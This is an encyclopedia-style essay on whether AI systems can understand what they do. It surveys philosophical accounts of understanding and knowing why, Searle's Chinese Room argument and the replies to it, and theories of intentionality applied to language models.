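# Can an AI system understand what it does? Understanding, knowing why and intelligence

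## What understanding is, and what it means to know why

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can understand what it says and does is a question in the philosophy of mind and the theory of knowledge. Philosophers argued about it long before there were language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People usually also ask whether a system that cannot explain its outputs is intelligent at all.

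Part of the difficulty lies in the word "understand", which people use of languages, of whole subjects and of single facts. A reader who has no Aeolic Greek will not understand a sentence in that dialect. Tell her that it means "The moon has set" and she knows at once what it is about, because she knows what it is for the moon to sink below the horizon. She lacked the language and nothing else. The example comes from Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?*

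Conversely, someone can give the correct reason for an event without grasping how it caused the event. Suppose a pupil comes home to find that her house has burned down, and a fire officer tells her that faulty wiring caused the fire. He is right, she trusts him, and she can tell her friends the cause, but she has no idea how wiring could start a fire. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard devised the original case, about a young boy, and concluded that the child knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, as Grimm reports in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. In this sense, understanding why means knowing the reasons for a fact and grasping them well enough to use them in new cases.

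### Accounts of understanding

Philosophers disagree about what the pupil is missing. Ludwig Wittgenstein described understanding as "seeing connections", and later writers, among them Jonathan Kvanvig and Stephen Grimm, have developed the idea that to understand is to grasp how pieces of information fit together. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find broad agreement on this point in the literature. The pupil has two facts, the bad wiring and the fire, joined by "because". An electrician can explain that worn insulation led to a spark or an overheated cable, which ignited the timber next to it. Connections alone are not enough, since a conspiracy theory can be very well connected. Kvanvig therefore also requires that the beliefs be true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021).

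Other philosophers focus on one kind of connection, the link between cause and effect. The usual test for grasping a cause, drawn from James Woodward's work, is whether a person can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In Michael Strevens's view, a person grasps a cause by first grasping how a conclusion follows from the premises of an explanation, and in a good explanation that logical structure mirrors the causal process in the world.

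Grimm applies Woodward's test to the fire. He argues that a child who sees that the house would still be standing if the wires had been sound already has some understanding, and that the fire chief has more. He compares the child to a cook who understands that his eyes are watering because of the onions he is chopping, and not because of the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds that the knife releases can say more, such as that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect, or that an onion bred without them would not. Grimm warns that if only the deepest account counted as understanding, almost nobody would understand anything. He also widens "cause" to include other kinds of dependence. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, and a painting may be beautiful because of its colours, though in neither case does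 one thing push another.

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher argue that understanding grows when a few principles come to cover many facts, so that a person has fewer facts to accept separately. The principle that a current gives off heat as it passes through a resistance explains why a toaster heats up, an old-fashioned light bulb glows, a fuse blows and the house burned. The pupil has to accept the fire as an isolated fact, and she will have to do the same with the next electrical fire she hears of.

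Alison Hills gives the most detailed account, and the easiest to turn into a test. She describes understanding as "cognitive control" over the relation between a fact and the reasons for it, and she spells out that control as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a thing is so believes that it is so, believes the correct reason for it, and in suitable circumstances can do all of the following:

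1. *Follow another person's explanation of the fact.* If the fire officer goes on to talk about insulation and overheating, the pupil is lost.
2. *Explain the fact in her own words.* She can say "faulty wiring" again, but she cannot say what the wiring did.
3. *Draw the conclusion from the reason.* Had somebody told her last week that the wiring was faulty, she would not have expected a fire.
4. *Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason.* A frayed extension lead under a neighbour's carpet does not worry her.
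5. *Give the right reason when told the fact.* This she can do, from memory.
6. *Give the right reason for a similar fact.* Shown a burned-out caravan with a charred socket, she has nothing to offer.

The pupil has only one of the six abilities, and a good memory is enough for that one. Abilities 4 and 6 matter most, because they call for answers that nobody has told her in advance. Hills makes the same point with a moral case, which Grimm retells. A person learns from a trusted authority that eating meat is wrong because of what animals suffer on modern farms. This person may have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions.

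These accounts compete as definitions, but someone with a practical decision to make can use them side by side without first settling which is right. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who has put a puzzling case to an AI model and received a surprising diagnosis. She may test the model's grasp of the disease in several ways. She may apply the test of the causal accounts and ask whether the model's answers would change with the factors that make a difference to the disease. She may ask, as Hills would, whether its success carries over to cases that are new in relevant ways. She may also check whether the diagnosis fits with the model's answers about complications and treatment, or try to find out whether the model has compressed its many cases into a rule.

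### Is understanding why only a kind of knowledge?

Hills treats the difference between knowing why and understanding why as one of kind. Knowledge passes easily from one person to another by telling, whereas abilities mostly do not, which would explain why the fire officer's words gave the pupil the first and not the second. Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, takes the opposite side. In the published version of the paper, *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), she defends the claim that knowing is "both necessary and sufficient for understanding". She first lays out the argument against her, with a parent and a child who have both heard about the wiring:

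1. The parent knows that faulty wiring burned the house down, and so does the child.
2. If both know this, they have the same propositional knowledge (knowledge that something is so) about why the house burned down.
3. If they have the same propositional knowledge about it, they both know why it happened.
4. The parent understands why it happened and the child does not.

It follows that the difference between them cannot be a difference in knowledge, and that knowing why is not enough for understanding why.

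Sliwa rejects premise 2, arguing that the parent understands better because the parent knows more. The parent already knew that cables fray, that frayed cables throw sparks, and that houses also burn because of forgotten candles, careless smokers and owners who want the insurance money. Hearing about the wiring lets the parent rule out those other causes, leaving only narrower questions, such as whether the fuse or the insulation was at fault. The child started with a cruder list of possibilities, perhaps including witches, and so learned less from the same sentence. If the child has no idea at all what faulty wiring might be, Sliwa doubts that the child knows why the house burned down. In that case, the child knows only that something the grown-ups call "faulty wiring" was responsible.

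Sliwa also appeals to how people talk. It sounds contradictory to say that a surgeon understands why a drug works but does not know why it works. Her opponents offer cases meant to show how someone could understand why without knowing why. In one from Hills, a school receives a batch of inaccurate history textbooks with a single accurate one among them, and by luck you get the accurate one. You read in it that Stalin caused the deaths of millions, and you conclude that he was evil. Hills says that you understand why he was evil but do not know why, because you could so easily have picked up a false book. Sliwa answers with a doctor who notices a faint rash only because the patient happened to hold her hand at a certain angle. Having seen the rash, the doctor surely knows which disease the patient has. If that sort of luck does not prevent the doctor from knowing, it is hard to see why it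 should prevent the reader from knowing.

Sliwa has the stronger argument about the fire, because the example compares two people with very different background knowledge and so cannot show that something other than knowledge makes the difference. Her view is weaker against an objection Grimm draws from Lewis Carroll's dialogue about a tortoise who accepts every premise of an argument and still does not draw the conclusion. Grimm concludes that assenting to premises is different from seeing what follows from them. Similarly, the pupil might accept twenty true sentences about cables and heat on trust and still see nothing wrong with the frayed lead next door. Defenders of the knowledge view can reply, with Emily Sullivan, that ordinary knowledge involves abilities too. For example, I know that the traffic light is red only if I would have noticed had it been green.

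That reply brings the two sides closer than they first appear. Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and Morita's *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* (2024) still counts the question among the most debated in the field. But both sides expect a person who understands electrical fires well to be worried by the extension lead. They disagree about whether that capacity is more knowledge or something else. Anyone testing a machine can leave this open, since on either view one correct sentence containing "because" is weak evidence of more than the slightest understanding.

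### Competence, consciousness and intelligence

Competence, or getting things right reliably, often comes with understanding but does not guarantee it. Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, gave many correct answers, but Big Questions Online denies that it had any grasp of what made them correct. Philosophers' standard human example is the chicken-sexer, who can sort day-old chicks by sex without being able to say how. It seems natural to say that such a person knows a chick's sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is much stranger to say that somebody understands the American Civil War but cannot explain anything about it. Even so, Grimm has argued that understanding can be inarticulate. A plausible example is a mechanic who can fix a type of engine she has never seen before but is very bad at describing what she did.

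Some philosophers hold that only a conscious being can understand anything. Linda Zagzebski makes "conscious transparency" part of understanding, which means that someone who understands can tell that she does. Grimm (2006) replies in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that understanding is no more transparent than knowledge is, and the psychological evidence favours him. Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. Henk de Regt separates the feeling of understanding, the "aha", from understanding itself, and argues that either can occur without the other. The feeling is therefore a poor test of understanding in people as well as in machines, though this leaves open whether a being with no experience at all could understand.

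Intelligence has no agreed definition. Some writers define it as the ability to reach goals in many environments, others as the ability to learn new skills quickly, and others as whatever intelligence tests measure. On most of these definitions, intelligence is a general capacity, whereas understanding is always of something in particular. The pupil may be the brightest child in her school and still not understand why her house burned down.

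### Three meanings of "it has no explanation"

When critics say of an AI system that it has no explanation for what it does, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that it has no *domain explanation*, which is an account of why something in the world is so. If a program predicts house fires from the age and postcode of buildings but contains no information about electric current or heat, it lacks a domain explanation of fires, however good its predictions are.

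They may mean that it has no *self-explanation*, no account of its own of why it produced a given output. The two are easy to confuse because the same question can call for either. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses the Earth's orbit to distinguish them. Someone who is asked why the Earth goes round the Sun should mention gravity. If she is asked to explain how she knows that it does, she should give her evidence, which may be only that she read it in a textbook. Even a perfect answer to one of these questions does not answer the other.

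Or they may mean that nobody has an *outside explanation*, an account from people or other tools of why the system produced its output. Engineers mean this when they call a system a black box.

Familiar cases show how independent the three are. An engineer can give a complete outside explanation of a pocket calculator, but the calculator cannot explain arithmetic or its own workings. The chicken-sexer has no self-explanation. An experienced physician may have an excellent domain explanation of a disease and still be wrong about which symptom led her to the diagnosis. There is no detailed outside explanation of her diagnosis either, because no neuroscientist can trace how her brain gets from seeing the rash to naming the disease.

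The physician example also shows why the lack of an outside explanation is weak evidence about whether a system has reasons. A reason here is information that bears on whether the output is right and that makes the difference to it. The rash was the physician's reason for the diagnosis, and it would have been her reason even if no one had known anything about how brains work. The reasons that govern an output are already in place before investigators work out how to explain it.

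Something similar has happened with neural networks, in an effect called "grokking". A network in training first seems only to memorise its examples. Much later, it quite suddenly starts to give correct answers for examples it has never seen. Beckmann and Queloz report that the network usually becomes simpler inside as this happens, as though a short rule had replaced a long list. In some small networks, researchers have since identified the rule. It governed the network's answers before they found it, while the network was still as opaque as it had been when it was only memorising. So opacity is not evidence that a system lacks reasons, or that it has good ones. A network that still relies on memorised examples, or on some accident of the data, looks the same from the outside until somebody tests it on new cases or examines its workings.

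### How a language model works, and how researchers look inside one

A language model begins as a network with a very large number of adjustable values, set at random. Its developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. For each prediction, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a training procedure then shifts the adjustable values slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. After many repetitions, the predictions become very good. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and use tools. To produce text, the finished model turns the tokens it has received into lists of numbers, transforms these through a series of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token.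 A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. This description is accurate, but Queloz and Beckmann point out that it fits a brilliant answer and a ludicrous one equally well. Training rewards correct predictions however the network makes them, whether by recalling passages, counting which words tend to follow which, or using something closer to a rule.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which of these is happening. They work out which internal computations produce a network's outputs, looking for patterns of activity that stand for particular things or properties ("features") and for connected components that together carry out a procedure ("circuits"). They have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every value inside a network, copy the network exactly, change one part of it and run it again. If they suspect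 that a pattern stands for a certain bridge, they can strengthen the pattern and see whether the bridge starts to appear in the model's output. The field is young, and Beckmann and Queloz describe it as having many intriguing results but little agreement on method or basic concepts.

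## The Chinese Room: whether running a program can be enough for understanding

A language model runs on a computer, and a computer only follows instructions for handling symbols. In his Chinese Room argument, the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued that following such instructions can never be enough for understanding, however good the results are. The argument is decades older than today's language models, and people still disagree about whether it applies to them.

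### The man in the room

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in response to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had built to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Any reader will infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, though this is never stated, and Schank's programs could give the same answer. They relied on stored information about what usually happens in restaurants, which Schank called a "script". Some enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories. Both claims rested on the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind, which Searle called "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

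To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing, although he knows no Chinese. He receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching it to the first, and then a third batch, with rules about which Chinese characters to hand back. The rules identify characters only by their shape. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third a set of questions, and what he hands back the answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

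The same people also give him stories in English, and his answers about those are just as good. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. Yet for the Chinese stories he has done everything that a computer running the program would do. Searle concludes that the computer does not understand them either. He says its understanding is "zero", rather than partial like his own understanding of German, which is poor.

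Like the reader who doesn't know Aeolic Greek, the man would understand the character for "hamburger" as soon as somebody told him what it meant. A computer has no first language in which to understand such an explanation, so typing one in would only give it more symbols.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes similar thought experiments that came before Searle's. Gottfried Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing against one another and nothing to explain a perception. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in plain English for a person to carry out by hand. That person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols are chess moves. In Anatoly Dneprov's 1961 story "The Game", 1,400 mathematics students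 fill a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Each student did only a small part of the work, so it is not surprising that none of them understood the sentence. Searle gave the whole program to one person, who can tell us whether he understands.

### The argument in steps

Searle set out the reasoning more formally in a book of 1984. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, it has three premises and a conclusion:

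1. *Programs are formal.* They specify what to do with symbols according to their form (syntax), whatever the symbols mean.
2. *Minds have contents.* A belief that it is raining is about the rain, so it has a meaning (semantics).
3. *Syntax is not enough for semantics.* Rules for handling symbols by their form do not give the symbols a meaning.
4. *Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.*

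The room is meant to support premise 3. The man has all the syntax but still does not know what the characters mean.

Searle denied only that anything could understand solely because it was running the right program. He thought it obvious that machines can think, because brains are machines and brains think, though people often take him to have said the opposite. He thought an artificial machine with nerve cells like ours could think too, and perhaps so could one with a different chemistry. He left it to science to find out whether Martians with brains made of something else could have minds, just as science has to find out whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

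He also made no prediction about what computers would be able to do. His thought experiment assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so a language model that passes a difficult exam is not a counterexample. To refute Searle, a critic has to reject one of the premises or show that the room does not support premise 3.

### A program and the machine that runs it

Few people deny that minds have contents, and premise 1 looks equally safe, but several critics complain that Searle moves too quickly from programs to computers. Daniel Dennett observes that a program on a shelf does nothing. A computer running it, however, is a physical system in which one event causes another. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe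 is not enough for making a cake.

Searle had an answer to this in 1980. The same program can run on an electronic computer, on water pipes, or on a contraption of small stones and toilet paper, so anything else those materials can do doesn't come from the program. Similarly, a cake is crumbly partly because of its flour and butter, not just its recipe. He also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and asked why a simulation of understanding should understand anything.

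The comparison with rain shows what follows from Searle's view, but it gives functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does in a system and not by what the system is made of, no reason to adopt that view. An artificial heart pumps blood, and it seems odd to call it a simulation of a heart when it could just as well be a heart made of different material. In Chalmers's view, a simulation of something is the real thing whenever being that thing depends only on how the parts work together. Functionalists believe that understanding is like this, while Searle believes that it is more like rain.

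In the 1990s Searle made the more radical claim that computation exists only relative to an observer. He said that even the molecules in a wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor, under a suitable interpretation. Critics such as Ned Block and Chalmers replied that a computer running WordStar would have behaved differently if the user had pressed a different key, and that nothing similar is true of the wall. That reply seems right, and it is a good reason to treat a running program as a real feature of a machine.

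### Where the understanding might be

The most common objection to Searle's argument, the "systems reply", is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. The system includes the man, the rulebook, the stored characters and the paper on which he does his working. The man is like the processor in a computer, and defenders of the reply don't need to claim that a processor understands Chinese.

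Searle responded by imagining that the man memorizes the rulebook and all the characters, does the work in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still has no idea which character means "hamburger". Searle also thought it absurd that a man who does not understand Chinese could, together with some bits of paper, form something that does.

The computer scientist John McCarthy was unconvinced. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he calls the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. He writes that everyone will agree that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but that Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding hold. In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), McCarthy returns to the memorised rulebook and compares the man to a computer running an interpreter, a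 program that carries out the instructions of another program. Computers do this all the time. An interpreter can run a chess program without containing any of the rules of chess, and the person operating Turing's paper machine may not know that a game is going on.

Searle had considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they are nothing like each other. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He also argued that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for a mind, his stomach would have one too, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

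The remark about the stomach is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that running any program amounts to understanding. But the memorised rulebook does not prove Searle's point, because the man need not understand everything that a system inside him understands. Jack Copeland's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a person catching a cricket ball. Something in the catcher's brain solves difficult equations, though the catcher may know no mathematics.

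David Cole gives a further reason to separate the man from whoever might understand Chinese. If the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not describe Searle's height or breakfast. Or suppose that a single program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean, and the answers in each language seem to come from someone who doesn't know the other. If there is understanding here, it cannot belong to the system as a whole, because one thing cannot both know Korean and not know it. It would have to belong to new minds created by the running program, much as a games console can run a clever character and a stupid one at the same time. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very hard to believe. He imagines the room enlarged to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and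 doubts that a disembodied understanding could arise from their work without affecting what they are aware of.

Cole's argument shows whose understanding it would be if there were any, but leaves open whether there is any. Leaving that open is enough to damage the thought experiment, because the man's ignorance of Chinese was the evidence that nothing in the room understood it. Searle can still fairly say that his critics have not explained how handling symbols could produce understanding.

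### Copying the brain

Other critics agreed with Searle about Schank's programs and asked him to imagine a better one. Suppose that a program copies every firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If the machine does not understand the story, how can she? (Another proposal was to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, to which Searle replied that the camera would only supply more symbols.)

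Searle first remarked that this was an odd reply from believers in strong AI, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaced the man's papers with water pipes. The rulebook now tells the man which valves to open and close, and each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse (a junction between neurons) in the Chinese speaker's brain. Answers in Chinese come out at the far end. Searle found it obvious that neither the man, the pipes, nor the two together understand Chinese. In his view, the program copies only the pattern of neuron firings and leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states.

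This version is weaker than the original. There, Searle knew that he himself would not understand the characters, and he could appeal to that. Here the man only turns valves, and the claim rests on the feeling that plumbing cannot understand anything. Leibniz's mill argument relies on the same feeling about machinery.

Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing the cells of a person's brain one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did. The person would go on talking as before. Pylyshyn pointed out that, if Searle is right, the words would at some stage stop meaning anything to the speaker, though no listener could notice. Chalmers uses a similar series of replacements to argue that nothing mental would disappear. Searle could accept Pylyshyn's conclusion, since he never claimed that behaviour reveals understanding. But he does not say which of the brain's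 powers matter, so he cannot say at what stage the words would lose their meaning.

### Other people's minds

We judge whether other people understand by what they say and do. Some critics concluded that if a computer passes the same tests, we should say that it understands too. Searle replied in a few lines that he was asking what we mean when we say that other people understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that we cannot mean that they run a certain program and give certain answers, because the man in the room does both without understanding.

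The distinction is a good one, and others agree that behaviour does not settle the matter. Ned Block, for example, imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous table. But Searle assumes in his answer that nothing in the room understands, and the systems and virtual mind replies are challenges to that assumption. He must deal with those replies before he can use the room against this objection.

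The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further problem of explaining why understanding evolved. Natural selection favours animals for what they do, so it cannot favour a creature that understands over one that merely processes information if the two behave exactly alike. Searle could reply that evolution had to work with living tissue, and that perhaps tissue can produce intelligent behaviour only through understanding, even if a computer can produce it another way. Similarly, birds evolved wings that flap, although aeroplanes fly without flapping.

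### Can we trust our intuition about the room?

Dennett calls the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a story that leads people to a conclusion without proving it. The argument does depend heavily on the feeling that a man shuffling symbols could not be part of anything that understands Chinese. Some arithmetic shows how much we have to imagine to picture the room.

To produce one token, a language model needs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of its parameters, or adjustable values. A small model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations. A man doing one operation a second without a break would need about 500 years to work out a single token. A reply of twenty tokens would take him some 10,000 years, on top of the time needed to work through the question. Printed at 500 to a page and 400 pages to a volume, the parameters would fill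 40,000 volumes. When Searle has the man memorise the rulebook and walk outdoors, the man would have to memorise something like this. He could not answer like a native speaker using one thick book, which is probably what most people picture when they hear the story.

Paul and Patricia Churchland used a similar difference of scale against Searle in 1990. In their example, someone in a dark room waves a magnet about, sees no light and concludes that James Clerk Maxwell was wrong to say that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Maxwell was right, but the hand moves far too slowly to make visible waves. The Churchlands argued that our intuitions about the Chinese Room are no more reliable, because we know so little about how understanding works. Steven Pinker agrees, and thinks that Searle has slowed the computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding. Dennett goes further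 and makes speed part of intelligence, arguing that an animal that thinks too slowly will not survive for long. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that supports Maudlin, meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we don't understand our own languages.

Searle would say that the magnet case is different because moving magnets have physical effects, while he thinks a program can only bring about its own next step. But he needs premise 3 to show that no understanding comes with those steps, and the Chinese Room was supposed to establish that premise.

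Cole reverses the story by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious and can feel its neighbours squirting chemicals at it. The neurons would not believe that together they produce someone who understands English, but they would be wrong.

None of this shows that the room understands Chinese, and some intuitions are worth keeping. It is very hard to believe that a thermostat has beliefs, and Searle had good reason to distrust a theory that implies it does. But a thermostat is simple, and we can easily follow how it works. The room would have to match a native speaker in any conversation, and people have no experience of rulebooks that can do that.

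### Does understanding require consciousness?

In 2010 Searle restated his conclusion, writing that the room had shown that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about Paris. His 1980 paper was about understanding and intentionality and mentioned consciousness only in passing. By 2010 he held that a mental state can be about something only if it could at least become conscious. Terry Horgan takes a similar view, and Stevan Harnad argues that a computer would lack the feeling of understanding even if it had sensors connecting its symbols to the world.

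If understanding requires consciousness, the systems reply is harder to accept, because its defenders must then say that the man and the rulebook together feel something as well as understand Chinese. But many philosophers reject this link between understanding and consciousness. Dennett accuses Searle of confusing meaning with consciousness of meaning. Fred Dretske holds that one state can carry information about another whether or not anyone is aware of it. Chalmers takes consciousness very seriously, but he thinks Searle's real subject had become consciousness, and he sees no reason why a silicon system could not be conscious.

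An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts against making experience the test of understanding. Somebody is asked for the sum of 5 and 7 and correctly answers 12, but while listening she has the experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. It seems more natural to say that she understood the question about 5 and 7 and had a strange experience than that she understood a question nobody asked. A defender of Searle could reply that the case is too bizarre to support any conclusion, but the Chinese Room is bizarre too.

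If understanding requires consciousness, the Chinese Room does not show whether a computer could be conscious. The man in the room is conscious the whole time. He can report that he does not experience understanding Chinese, but if the program had produced something else that was conscious, he could not report its experience.

### What changes when the program is learned

Schank's team wrote its programs' rules by hand, so the information about restaurants came from people who already understood restaurants. Nobody writes such rules for a language model. The writer Robert Wright argues in *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, an essay in his newsletter NonZero, that this difference is fatal to Searle's argument. In a book published in June 2026, he gives a similar account of how models represent words.

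Wright (2026), in *The God Test*, starts with a graph that plots animals by how deadly and how fast they are. A rattlesnake might sit at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). During training, a language model builds a similar map of words with thousands of dimensions, on which "shoe" lies closer to "boot" than to "tree". Nobody tells it where to put the words. Wright also describes a 1986 experiment in which Geoffrey Hinton trained a network of about ninety artificial neurons on information from family trees. Nobody had told the network about the difference between the sexes, but when Hinton examined its activity, he found that it separated words such as "niece" and "sister" from "nephew" and "brother".

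Wright told a journalist that he had been wrong in 1983 to assume that people would have to put the connection between words and meanings into the machine themselves (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*).

In NonZero, Wright argues that a language model differs from Searle's room. The man's rulebook turns one string of meaningless characters into another, with no representation of meaning in between. A language model has such a representation, its map, and uses it to choose its words. Wright therefore rejects the claim that AI has syntax but no semantics. He admits that this does not prove that models understand, only that Searle's followers need a new argument. He also proposes a definition of understanding that leaves out consciousness. By this definition, a system understands if it processes information with structures that do the same job as those the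 human brain relies on for understanding.

Eric Holloway defends Searle in Mind Matters' *Tech Hype Watch* (2024), published by a centre committed to human exceptionalism. He says that the man in the room would now be looking up ones and zeros instead of Chinese characters. The procedure is much more complicated, but the man is still looking up symbols and applying rules to them. Holloway adds that no future computer could be different, because he takes the Church-Turing thesis to mean that everything physical reduces to computation. He is mistaken about the thesis, although his main point does not depend on it. The thesis is about which calculations anyone can carry out by following step-by-step rules, and it does not imply that a brain or a storm is a computation.

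On that main point he is right. Searle meant his argument to hold for a system "regardless of how it was programmed". A trained model's parameters are numbers, and the instructions for using them don't specify what the numbers stand for. Training also consists of rules for adjusting numbers, and given far more time than the universe has existed, the man could follow those rules by hand and learn no Chinese. So if premise 3 is true of rules that people write, it is also true of rules produced by training. The map does not refute premise 3 either, because a follower of Searle will say that a position on it means "tiger" only to people who already know about tigers.

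Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, makes the more modest claim that the Chinese Room is persuasive because people picture a person with a static rulebook, and that modern systems no longer fit that picture. This is plausible for a model in training. But after training, the parameters usually stay fixed while the model answers questions, so a man working through them by hand would still have a static rulebook.

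Learning does undermine one of Searle's claims, that any meaning a computer seems to have is only in the minds of its programmers and users. This was believable when programmers typed in what happens in restaurants. But Hinton did not tell his network which relatives were female, and no user was interpreting its activity while it learned to distinguish them from the male ones. Searle could still say that the network's activity is not *about* women and men, but he would need a reason other than that somebody put the distinction there.

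## Whether a machine's internal states can be about anything

Searle's followers can deny that the activity in Hinton's network was *about* women and men, even though it separated the words for them. Whether they are right depends on what makes a state of a brain or a machine about something else. Philosophers have several theories of this, which give different answers for language models.

### Original and derived intentionality

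Franz Brentano brought the term "intentionality" into modern philosophy in 1874 to describe how mental states have objects. Anyone who hopes must hope for something, and anyone who believes must believe something. Brentano thought that nothing purely physical had this property, and he used it to define the mind. The object of a mental state, unlike that of a physical act such as kicking, need not exist. Explorers searched for El Dorado, for example. Despite its name, intentionality has no special connection with intending to act, which is just one of many mental states with an object.

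A map of Paris is about Paris only because people drew it to show the city and use it to find their way. If floodwater happened to leave the same lines in the mud, they would not be about anything. Someone's belief that the Louvre is north of the Seine doesn't seem to need a reader. Philosophers call the map's intentionality *derived* and the belief's *original*.

A thermostat is harder to classify. A metal strip inside it bends as the room cools and switches on the heating, and people may say the thermostat "thinks" the room is too cold. Searle considers this a figure of speech. The "20" on the dial means 20 degrees only because a manufacturer printed it there. But the strip bends with the temperature whether or not anyone is looking, and some theories treat that as the beginning of original intentionality.

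A language model's text has at least derived intentionality, because people read it. It is disputed whether the model's internal states have any intentionality of their own. Not every state can get its meaning from an interpreter, as a map does from its readers, because the interpreter's states would then need interpreters too, and so on forever. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a theory of content (what a state is about) must therefore rely on relations that don't already involve meaning.

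### What gives a state its content

Causal theories start from cases like smoke, which carries information about fire because fire causes it. Dretske built his account of the mind on information of this kind. Such theories have difficulty explaining mistakes. A cow on a dark night may cause someone to think "horse". If a thought were about whatever causes it, this one would be about both horses and dimly lit cows, and the person could never be wrong. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that cows cause the thought only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause it if cows never had.

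A language model trained on text has a long causal connection to horses. Horses affect people, people write about them, and the text shapes the model. The length of the chain is not a serious problem, since most people know of quarks and ancient cities only through books and other people's instruments. The harder problem is identifying which link in the chain a state inside the model is about. A state that responds to text about horses also responds to certain words, so a causal theory has to explain why the state is about the animals and not the words.

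Ruth Millikan argues that what an internal state is about depends on its history. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump because pumping kept our ancestors alive. Similarly, a mechanism in a frog's brain makes it snap at small dark moving things, and the mechanism survived because those things were often food. When the frog snaps at a lead pellet, the mechanism has failed to do what evolution selected it for, so the frog has made a mistake. On this theory, a language model's states are about the world only if training selected them for tracking the world. Oddly, the theory also implies that an identical network assembled by chance would represent nothing.

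Gilbert Harman, Ned Block and Robert Brandom explain a state's content by the part it plays in reasoning. Someone who understands "and", for example, can infer from "it is cold and wet" that it is cold. A model that handles such inferences well seems to have much of what this theory requires, but the three philosophers define that role differently. Harman includes perception and action. Block limits the role to what happens inside the head and adds a separate account of how words connect to the world. Brandom thinks of reasoning as a social practice in which people commit themselves to claims and owe one another reasons for them. By his standard, a model would have to draw the right conclusions and also be answerable for what it asserts.

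Dennett says we take the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. This works well for a chess computer, whose next move is much easier to predict from the state of the game than from its wiring. In Dennett's view, if the strategy works reliably and reveals patterns we would otherwise miss, there is no further fact about whether the thing *really* has beliefs. On this view, a language model could easily count as having some beliefs, though a thermostat might also count as having a few very simple ones. Searle would say that Dennett has explained only when it is useful to talk as if something had beliefs.

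### Giving the computer a camera

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, but the man in the Chinese Room has no such contact with what his symbols stand for. The robot reply is to put the computer in a body with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, and let it learn as a child does. Defenders of this reply can accept that syntax is not enough for semantics, but they hold that a computer can have more than syntax.

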